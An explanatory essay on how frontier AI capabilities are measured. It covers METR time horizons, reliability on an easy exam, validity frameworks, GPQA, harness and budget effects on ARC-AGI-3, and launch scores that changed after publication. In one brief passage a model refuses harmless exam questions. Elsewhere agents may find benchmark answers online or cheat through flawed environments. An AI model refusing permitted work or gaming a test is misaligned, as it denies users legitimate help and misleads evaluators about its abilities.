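METR released an update with much longer tasks on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update includes open-ended work that no script can grade, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests for AI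 systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing where METR set the bar, and similar questions will keep arising for tasks that depend on expert judgment.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. An error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour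 horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks. If it did, the growth rate might change too.

The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of these refinements. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131.

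Time horizons address the complaint about benchmark scores mainly by using a unit everyone knows, hours, but doubling the human time does not always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A chart of doublings will exaggerate progress in the first range.

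A time horizon also depends on the kind of work being timed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as on Google's. Part of that gap may come from the projections, which Naam took from a conversion of ECI scores into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon, but that relationship may not hold for today's models. The direction of Naam's finding is still believable, because METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at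 the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard for an employee. A better unit of measurement doesn't settle a test's construct validity, which is how well the test represents the ability in a claim.

### Reliability

Even 80% reliability is too low for a lot of work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability with questions so easy that a good model should never miss them. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

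The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill, for instance with different names or a different layout. The Google researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had gotten wrong. They also had four people answer each original question without a calculator or other tools, and dropped the family if fewer than three answered correctly. After a further check for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, 136 of 315 families remained.

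Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers on a single try. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. The researchers calculate this from the six answers to each question. If one of the six is wrong, a random selection of four leaves it out only a third of the time, so one wrong answer cuts the family's score by two thirds.

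The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict score, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. Independent errors would have caused a much larger drop. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, a model with 97.8% on a single try would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 92.4%.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right, if every answer were independent | All 16 right, if only the four questions were independent | All 16 right, measured |
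|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

The fourth column is calculated from how often a model answers the same question correctly four times in a row, assuming only that success on one question doesn't predict success on the next. It is within about four points of the measured result for every model. A model that misses a question therefore tends to miss it again, much as GPT-5.6 Sol kept failing the same SRE-Bench tasks, but it usually gets the three closely related questions right. Kelly and colleagues found one family in which 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while nearly all answers to the other three were correct.

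This is awkward for users, because success on one question is weak evidence that the model will succeed on a similar one. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

The exam also ranks models differently from the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares the top of the index, came ninth on the exam with a strict score of 73.7%. It lost some points by refusing a few harmless questions, but counting its refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise its score to 76.9%, still well behind the leaders.

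The researchers chose questions that trip models up, so the 86% is not a failure rate for daily use, where models should do better. A Gemini model graded the answers and Gemini made most of the pictures, although OpenAI's models took the top two places. A more serious gap is that people answered each original question once and never saw the variants, so nobody knows how many people would get 16 out of 16. On the questions that made it into the exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try scores of the five best models.

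By the usual measure, this exam was close to saturation when it was released. Given four tries at each question, nearly every model got at least one answer right in every family of questions. When all 16 answers in a family must be right, the top five models' scores span 12 points. A stricter scoring rule can therefore keep an easy test useful for longer, as harder questions do for an index.

### When an ability is new at the frontier

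Anyone who claims that an ability is new at the frontier should state what the task is, how often the model succeeds and what each attempt costs. They should also identify the earlier models that fell short under the same conditions and the people whose performance serves as the comparison. Readers need these comparisons to judge whether the ability is new and whether a high score came from a task that anyone can do in a minute.

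The right success rate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 50% success rate is plenty for a mathematician who can have a computer check each proof, but useless for a pharmacy that sends out whatever the model writes. A model's advance can also be a lower cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index while producing about 27,000 tokens per task instead of 78,000, although OpenAI's launch table had shown Fable 5.1 ahead on that index. Companies charge different prices per token, so using fewer tokens doesn't always cost less, and a claim about cost should be in dollars.

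On Humanity's First Exam, a test of elementary questions about text and images, GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 answers in a family right 92.4% of the time (±4.3 points) at a very high effort setting. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 83.4% (±5.8 points), also at very high effort. This suggests a gain in reliability, but the advantage disappears at low effort, where the newer model scores 74.3% and the older one 80.9%. The margins of error overlap at low effort, so the newer model may not be worse. OpenAI could fairly say that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra on these questions if the user pays for the extra reasoning. It could not say that the model is more reliable than a person, because no person has taken the test in that form.

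## Matching the claim to the test

The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra on these questions stays close to what Humanity's First Exam measured. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is the better reasoner goes much further, though a developer could cite the same score for either. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel, Wang and Koyejo, offers three questions for such cases: what exactly is the developer claiming, what did it actually test, and do the two match?

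A claim can be about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as the share of arithmetic problems a model gets right. A construct is abstract, like intelligence or reasoning, and testers have to infer it from what they can measure. Correct arithmetic is good evidence that a model would work as a calculator, but very weak evidence that it is intelligent.

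*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper behind the brief, uses the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might conclude from this that the model can also do the linear algebra exercises in a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The paper treats the first conclusion as reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. That is generous, since contestants need no university mathematics, but the conclusion is easy to test by giving the model the exercises. No single test could settle the second conclusion, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and a sense of one's own limits.

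Asking whether a benchmark is valid makes little sense without specifying the claim it is meant to support. As the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues take five kinds of validity from psychology and education. The expense-claim task in OSWorld 2.0 can illustrate them. Suppose a company tests its agent on a hundred similar tasks and announces that the agent can handle a firm's expenses.

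Content validity is how well the test covers what the claim covers. If all the receipts are in English and none are missing, the test leaves out a good part of the job. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, such as the firm's own accounting software. Criterion validity is whether the score correlates with another measurable result that matters, such as the share of expense claims that the accounts department accepts. A tester can compare the score with an established measure taken at the same time, or check whether it predicts later results.

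Construct validity matters if the company says that its agent has "administrative judgment", which nobody can measure directly. Scores on the parts of the test should relate to each other as a theory of administrative judgment would predict (structural validity). Agents that score well should also do well on other tests of administrative judgment (convergent validity). And the score shouldn't mostly reflect something else, such as how well an agent reads small print in a screenshot (discriminant validity).

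Consequential validity concerns what people do with the score. If the firm dismisses the clerk who used to check the claims and wrong payments go up, the score led to a bad decision, even if it was accurate. Denny Borsboom and two other psychologists argued in 2004 that such consequences don't affect validity, and that a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A buyer has to consider the consequences under either definition.

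The claim determines which kinds of validity need the most checking. Content and external validity always need checking. Criterion validity matters most when a developer measures one thing and makes a claim about another measurable thing, and construct validity matters most when the claim is about something abstract. A firm can often avoid having to define an abstract quality such as administrative judgment if the score reliably predicts a measurable result, such as how many claims the accounts department accepts.

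### From GPQA to "graduate-level reasoning"

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard even for someone with a search engine. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the right field got 65%, or 74% not counting mistakes they later recognized as clear slips. Skilled people from other fields got 34% with unlimited web access and more than half an hour per question, not much better than the 25% they would get by guessing. In 2024 Anthropic presented the test as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

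Salaudeen and colleagues examine three claims that someone might base on a high GPQA score. The narrowest is that the model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA measures almost exactly that, apart from some statistical error. It would help to map the questions by subfield, in case some subfields are overrepresented and others neglected, and to compare the score with results on other multiple-choice science tests.

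The next claim is that the model accurately answers graduate-level questions in specialized sciences. This is broader than what GPQA tests, which is multiple-choice questions in three subjects. A model that finds the right option by eliminating the others might not be able to produce the answer without them, so a tester would need open-ended questions, including some from fields such as medicine and engineering. The tester should also check whether models with higher GPQA scores do better on graduate exams, oral defenses and research proposals.

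The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason. The main difficulty in testing this is separating reasoning from recall. The 34% shows that a person can't simply look up the answers in half an hour, but a model trained on a large part of the scientific literature might still recall them. A tester would need to show that GPQA scores correlate more closely with scores on reasoning tests, such as the logic questions in law school admission exams, than with scores on tests of pure recall. The model should also do well on proofs, puzzles and legal or philosophical arguments, because reasoning is supposed to carry over between subjects.

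The paper rates the evidence for each claim:

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Content | Criterion | Construct | External | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable (hardly needed) | Reasonable | Caution |
| Answers graduate-level questions in specialized sciences | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution |
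| Has general reasoning ability | Caution | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Caution |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment of the evidence in the original GPQA paper alone, so later studies could improve the ratings. One rating has probably become worse, because the researchers expected the gap between models and human experts to discourage exaggerated claims, and leading models have since overtaken the experts.

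"Graduate-level" also implies a comparison with people. A model that scores 70% beats the experts' 65% but not their 74%. More importantly, a physics student who can answer these questions has usually spent years in laboratories and seminars, so an examiner can assume the student has many abilities the exam didn't test. Nobody has shown that a model that can answer the questions also has those abilities.

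A company that claims its model can diagnose patients because it scores well on GPQA has to show that the test measures scientific reasoning, that medical reasoning is similar enough to it, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. If the company tests the model on diagnosis instead, it doesn't have to show any of these things, but a claim that patients benefit still requires a trial.

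### Validity as an argument

In educational testing, Michael Kane developed an account in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, and the person making the interpretation has to argue for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this account to machine learning. In their notation, an inference has the form:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores of a set of models don't imply a conclusion on their own. The conclusion also depends on assumptions, which someone has to defend. The procedure is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compares the steps in such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one failed span can make the whole bridge useless.

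Freiesleben and Zezulka work through ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For years, researchers treated lower error rates on it as progress in image recognition generally. That takes three inferences:

- From the test photographs to new ones of the same kind. When another team rebuilt the dataset by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same.
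- From ImageNet to other image benchmarks. A comparison of 16 models found nearly the same order on other datasets. In other studies, scores dropped sharply after even small changes to the images.
- From benchmarks to the task of recognizing images. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures could reasonably have several labels, but each has only one. The contest also allowed five guesses, so a model could get full credit for a picture of a schnauzer if its other guesses were a tiger and a shovel.

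Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a fairly good guide to which model is better at recognizing images, but a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong. With language models, even the ranking can change from one test to another. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index but came ninth on Humanity's First Exam. Anyone who relies on a ranking of language models therefore has to show that it holds for the tasks in question.

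A claim that something is impossible also has to match the test behind it. In a 2017 contest, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, including their school grades and whether their families were in hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score was 0.23. This is weak evidence that such outcomes are unpredictable, because the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables, and later interviews found causes that the survey had missed. One child had better grades than predicted because of a strong network of people outside her immediate family. A language model's failure in one harness is similarly weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

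### Theory and statistics

Benchmark authors do worst at showing construct validity, which means that a test measures the capability it is meant to measure. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a review of 445 benchmarks found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of it. Two papers from early 2026 propose different remedies.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that researchers begin with theory. A nomological network is a map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to tasks that people can measure. Psychologists have one for human reasoning, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and general intelligence at the top. A reasoning benchmark would combine several narrow tasks, such as continuing number sequences, solving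 syllogisms and planning. Researchers would then check whether the scores fit the network's predictions. For instance, models' reasoning scores should correlate with their working memory but not with their emotional intelligence.

If the scores don't fit the theory, either the benchmark or the theory is wrong, and we can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. This problem comes up in practice, since some studies find that language models reason extremely well but have very poor working memory. The tests may be bad, or a theory of human abilities may not describe language models.

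Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that appeared online in February 2026, begins with the scores. Any one mathematics benchmark may have wrong answers or leaked questions, but there are many such benchmarks, and combining them should give a better estimate. The usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. In the simplest version, which *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out as one of several rival models, there is just one:

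result of model i on question j = λⱼ × gᵢ + error

Here gᵢ is the model's general ability and λⱼ is how strongly the question depends on it.

Kearns applied factor analysis to a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor, supposedly a general ability, mostly tracked the number of parameters. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities and those abilities influence the scores, allowing for measurement error. After accounting for complexity, it fit the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted results on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

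The two sides are closer than they look, since both judge a benchmark by how its scores correlate with others. Freiesleben is right that statistics alone can't show what a cluster of benchmarks measures. Someone still has to decide whether it is reasoning or familiarity with exam questions. Combining benchmarks also removes only the errors that differ between them, so if every test in the cluster leaked into the training data, the combined score will be too high as well. But Kearns's approach has the advantage that a wrong prediction about a new test would reveal its failure. Ideally, a developer who claims that a model can reason should say in advance what results to expect if the claim is true, as Freiesleben wants, and then predict scores on tests not used in the analysis.

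Outsiders can't apply Kearns's model directly to most leading systems because it needs parameter counts, which developers keep secret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a check on 56 benchmarks that needs only their results. It tests whether benchmarks said to measure the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks said to measure different concepts. If two "reasoning" tests agree no better with each other than with a programming test, readers learn nothing from the label "reasoning".

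### Inferring a broad ability from many narrow ones

There is statistical support for the objection that these requirements, such as a nomological network, are too strict, and that a model that does well in law, chemistry and programming must have some general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. If all one knows about a model is that it did well on nine of these tests, it is reasonable to expect it to do well on the tenth.

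But these percentages describe differences across a sample of 156 models, which is bound to include both weak and strong ones. Leading models are much closer in general ability, so it is of little use for predicting which of them will score higher on a particular benchmark. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is no use for predicting which ten-year-olds read well. Suppose that scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and that general ability explains 75% of the variance. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of 10 points (20 × √0.25), so two models with exactly the same general ability could easily differ by 10 or 15 points on that benchmark. By comparison, the top three systems on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard were within about five points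 of each other.

Even the wider samples contain exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge, though some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work in which models with identical overall scores had very different strengths. The 75% can also count against the objection, a point made in the paper that reports it. If ten benchmarks largely measure the same thing, passing all ten is much less impressive than passing ten different tests.

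A model's successes support a broader claim about its capabilities when the tested tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that the claim covers. If a model succeeds on 60 out of 60 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, one can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 95% of the collection (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If a developer picked the 60 successes from 600 attempts, they show only that the model can sometimes do such tasks. The tasks should also vary in format and scoring, so that one shortcut can't explain all the successes.

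A developer could show that a model answers most undergraduate exam questions by sampling exams from many subjects and reporting the failures. Those results would not support a claim that the model can run a laboratory, because the sample included no laboratory work. Inferring success on easy tasks from success on hard ones is also risky, since models that solve research problems still miscount steaming coffee mugs.

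A general score may not be the best guide to how well a model will do a particular job. *One Capability or Many?* reports that, across ten models, benchmarks for specific occupations usually predicted scores on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, at least as well as general benchmarks did.

### Choosing a test for the claim

Even when the tasks suit the claim, the harness may not. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which came out in May, matches three kinds of claim with the harness and evidence that each requires:

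| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest performance: the system can do this kind of task when the setup brings out its best | The best setup that a capable user could reasonably have, including tools and budget | Harness, tools, effort, tokens, cost and time; how testers tried to get the best result; why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
| Comparison: system A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
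| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand a given kind of attack | A setup for the strongest attack that such an attacker could plausibly make | Safeguards and behavior tested, method of attack, harness and budget |

The first two kinds of claim call for different test setups. A shared harness makes a comparison fair but can hide what a model is capable of. On long cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. Results from a harness without that feature would have understated the model's capability.

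Results also depend on the budget a model is given. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the token limit in one of its cybersecurity tests from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI advises testers to call such a result a lower bound, which seems right. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If a computer can check the answers, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts at $2 each costs about $20 per success, which is good enough for some users.

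OpenAI, a company that outside evaluators are supposed to check, wrote the guidance and suggests its own Codex as the shared harness for coding tests. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but it may still suit OpenAI's models better than rival models. Evaluators could reduce that risk by choosing several harnesses from different developers before testing, which the guidance allows.

OpenAI wrote these rules for outside evaluators, but they also apply to its own launch of GPT-6 Astra three months later. OpenAI called Astra "the world's best computer use model", which is a comparison, but the score behind that claim is evidence of strongest performance. The score supports a more modest claim, that Astra earned 72.6% of the available credit on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0 at its best effort setting.

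## Repeating a developer's test

An outsider who wants to check even that modest claim has to run the test again. The second run is never an exact copy of the first. The evaluator has to choose a model version, a way to access it, a prompt, a harness, tools, a budget, a scorer and a number of runs, and the developer may have chosen differently on any of these. Epoch AI has reported how much several of these choices change a score. Its figures come from models released in 2025, so they are best read as rough estimates of the effects, and at least one effect in 2026 was much larger.

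### From the model to the score

One name can cover several versions of a model. Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that in 2025 Meta denied publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. In a more innocent case, OpenAI ran the medical test HealthBench Professional on Claude Fable 5.1 and let Claude Opus 5 answer whenever Anthropic's service refused a request, so the score for "Fable 5.1" partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

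A model's score can also depend on how evaluators access it. They usually use a programming interface (API), and a company may offer both an old one and a new one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported improvements of up to 3% from its newer API on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated user.

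Many companies host the same open-weight models. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest GPQA questions, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. One host never received the effort setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids, so part of the spread in scores reflects outages. New models fared worst because their hosts were still fixing bugs during the period when demand for scores is highest.

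The prompt matters less for simple tests than for agents. Four common programs for running GPQA Diamond word their instructions differently and set different levels of randomness. When Epoch AI varied both for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. For the agentic coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a paragraph of advice, such as not to create needless test files. OpenAI didn't tune the advice for the test, but an evaluator who leaves it out may still get a lower score.

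According to Epoch AI, the harness had the largest effect on overall performance. Changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The effect isn't always that large. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent does technical work by typing commands, Astra scored 57.9% in OpenAI's own run, 59.1% in Artificial Analysis's main index, and 56% when Artificial Analysis ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The test has only 66 tasks, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

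Tools usually come with the harness. Web search is the riskiest one to add, because an agent may find the answers online. The environment, meaning the computer the agent works on, can also fail. OpenAI managed to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its models o3 and o4-mini. Solving all of the missing 23 rather than none would raise a model's score on the full set by 4.6 percentage points. Epoch AI considers the environment's effect moderate unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat.

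A budget can limit money, time, tokens or turns. OpenAI built a version of the hacking test ExploitBench from 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. The score doubled, but on 20 flaws the difference is about one more success.

Finally, the result depends on how the answers are graded. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grading models and updated one of its tests in August, most scores on its Intelligence Index moved by less than a point and none by more than 2.7. A different scoring rule can change a score far more. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Astra scores 68.5%. But Astra completes every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the workflows. OpenAI reports 41.4%, so it evidently used the stricter rule. Anyone who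 compared that figure with 68.5% would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had understated its model's performance.

With the strict rule, Artificial Analysis and OpenAI report similar results. Fable 5.1 scores 32.1% in Artificial Analysis's test and 31.4% in OpenAI's table, while Opus 5 scores 28.3% and 26.9%. The agreement is more impressive because Artificial Analysis used 657 tasks that it keeps private.

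### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The harness mattered most in ARC-AGI-3, a test that OpenAI featured at Astra's launch. It is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 that the foundation guards tightly for a competition. When the benchmark came out in March, the best model scored 0.5%.

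The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. The ratio can't exceed 1.15, so one lucky shortcut won't distort the result. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed, and the final score is the average over all games.

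Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation set the human figure at roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as a typical person who succeeded. Many people did not succeed, and the foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

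#### The two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from July, attributes much of the low score to the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

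OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one turn to the next, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, in which the system summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

In September the foundation ran Astra on the semi-private games both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the results at each effort setting:

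| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

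The best score, 99.9%, cost about $7,000 less than the best score in the Standard harness. More effort usually made a run cheaper, presumably because a player who understands the game needs fewer turns. Even so, $18,817 for 55 games is about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses probably accounts for much of the gain. The foundation switched reasoning retention and compaction together, so the table can't separate their effects. Oddly, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness. That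 could be bad luck in one run, or the model may write fuller notes when it can't reason privately.

#### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't belong side by side

OpenAI's launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Astra's score comes from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the 92-point gap reflects both a better model and a better harness. A footnote mentions Astra's harness, but news sites left it out. One of them, TNW, later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the same harness and games, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That 55-point difference is the part of the gap that can reasonably be credited to the model.

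Another fair comparison would use OpenAI's settings for both models. Sol's 38.3% is not quite comparable with Astra's 99.9%, because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from the semi-private ones. Adjusting for the difference is hard because the foundation has contradicted itself about which set is easier. Its April paper describes the public games as materially easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's official scores are consistent with the paper, at 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

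OpenAI had benefited from a similar mismatch in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the official test. The two scores came from different harnesses and almost certainly from different sets of games.

#### The case for each harness

The foundation originally wanted official scores from models with no special harness, because a high score with a harness built for particular games mostly measures the ingenuity of the people who built it. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

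Retained reasoning and compaction are different because OpenAI didn't design them for these games and any API customer can use them. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, made the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that are open to all users. He conceded "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

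OpenAI's best argument is that it trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The human testers could also remember their recent thoughts. The adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens, but these figures cover only the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. There were 167 of these out of 480 (80 public and semi-private games at six settings), so the figures leave out most of the games where the Standard harness caused trouble.

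The foundation, however, expects a future AGI to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. The Standard harness is also the only one that tests every company's models the same way. If Astra beats a Claude model when each uses its own developer's adapter, the adapters may explain the difference. TNW reports that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia, so a nearly perfect result doesn't prove that Astra is far ahead of its rivals. The foundation now publishes both scores, each labeled with its harness.

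The foundation declined to call Astra an AGI, though it described the result as a major milestone and found that Astra, with the adapter at max effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks. Mike Knoop, the other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

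### Scores that changed after the launch

A re-run also needs a fixed number to compare with, and for a while OpenAI's launch post didn't provide one. Forlini went through archived copies of the post from September 3 and found that several scores had changed within hours. Some changed back later:

| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Later copies | The post as it now stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, OpenAI's hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
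| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same test | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83.0% |
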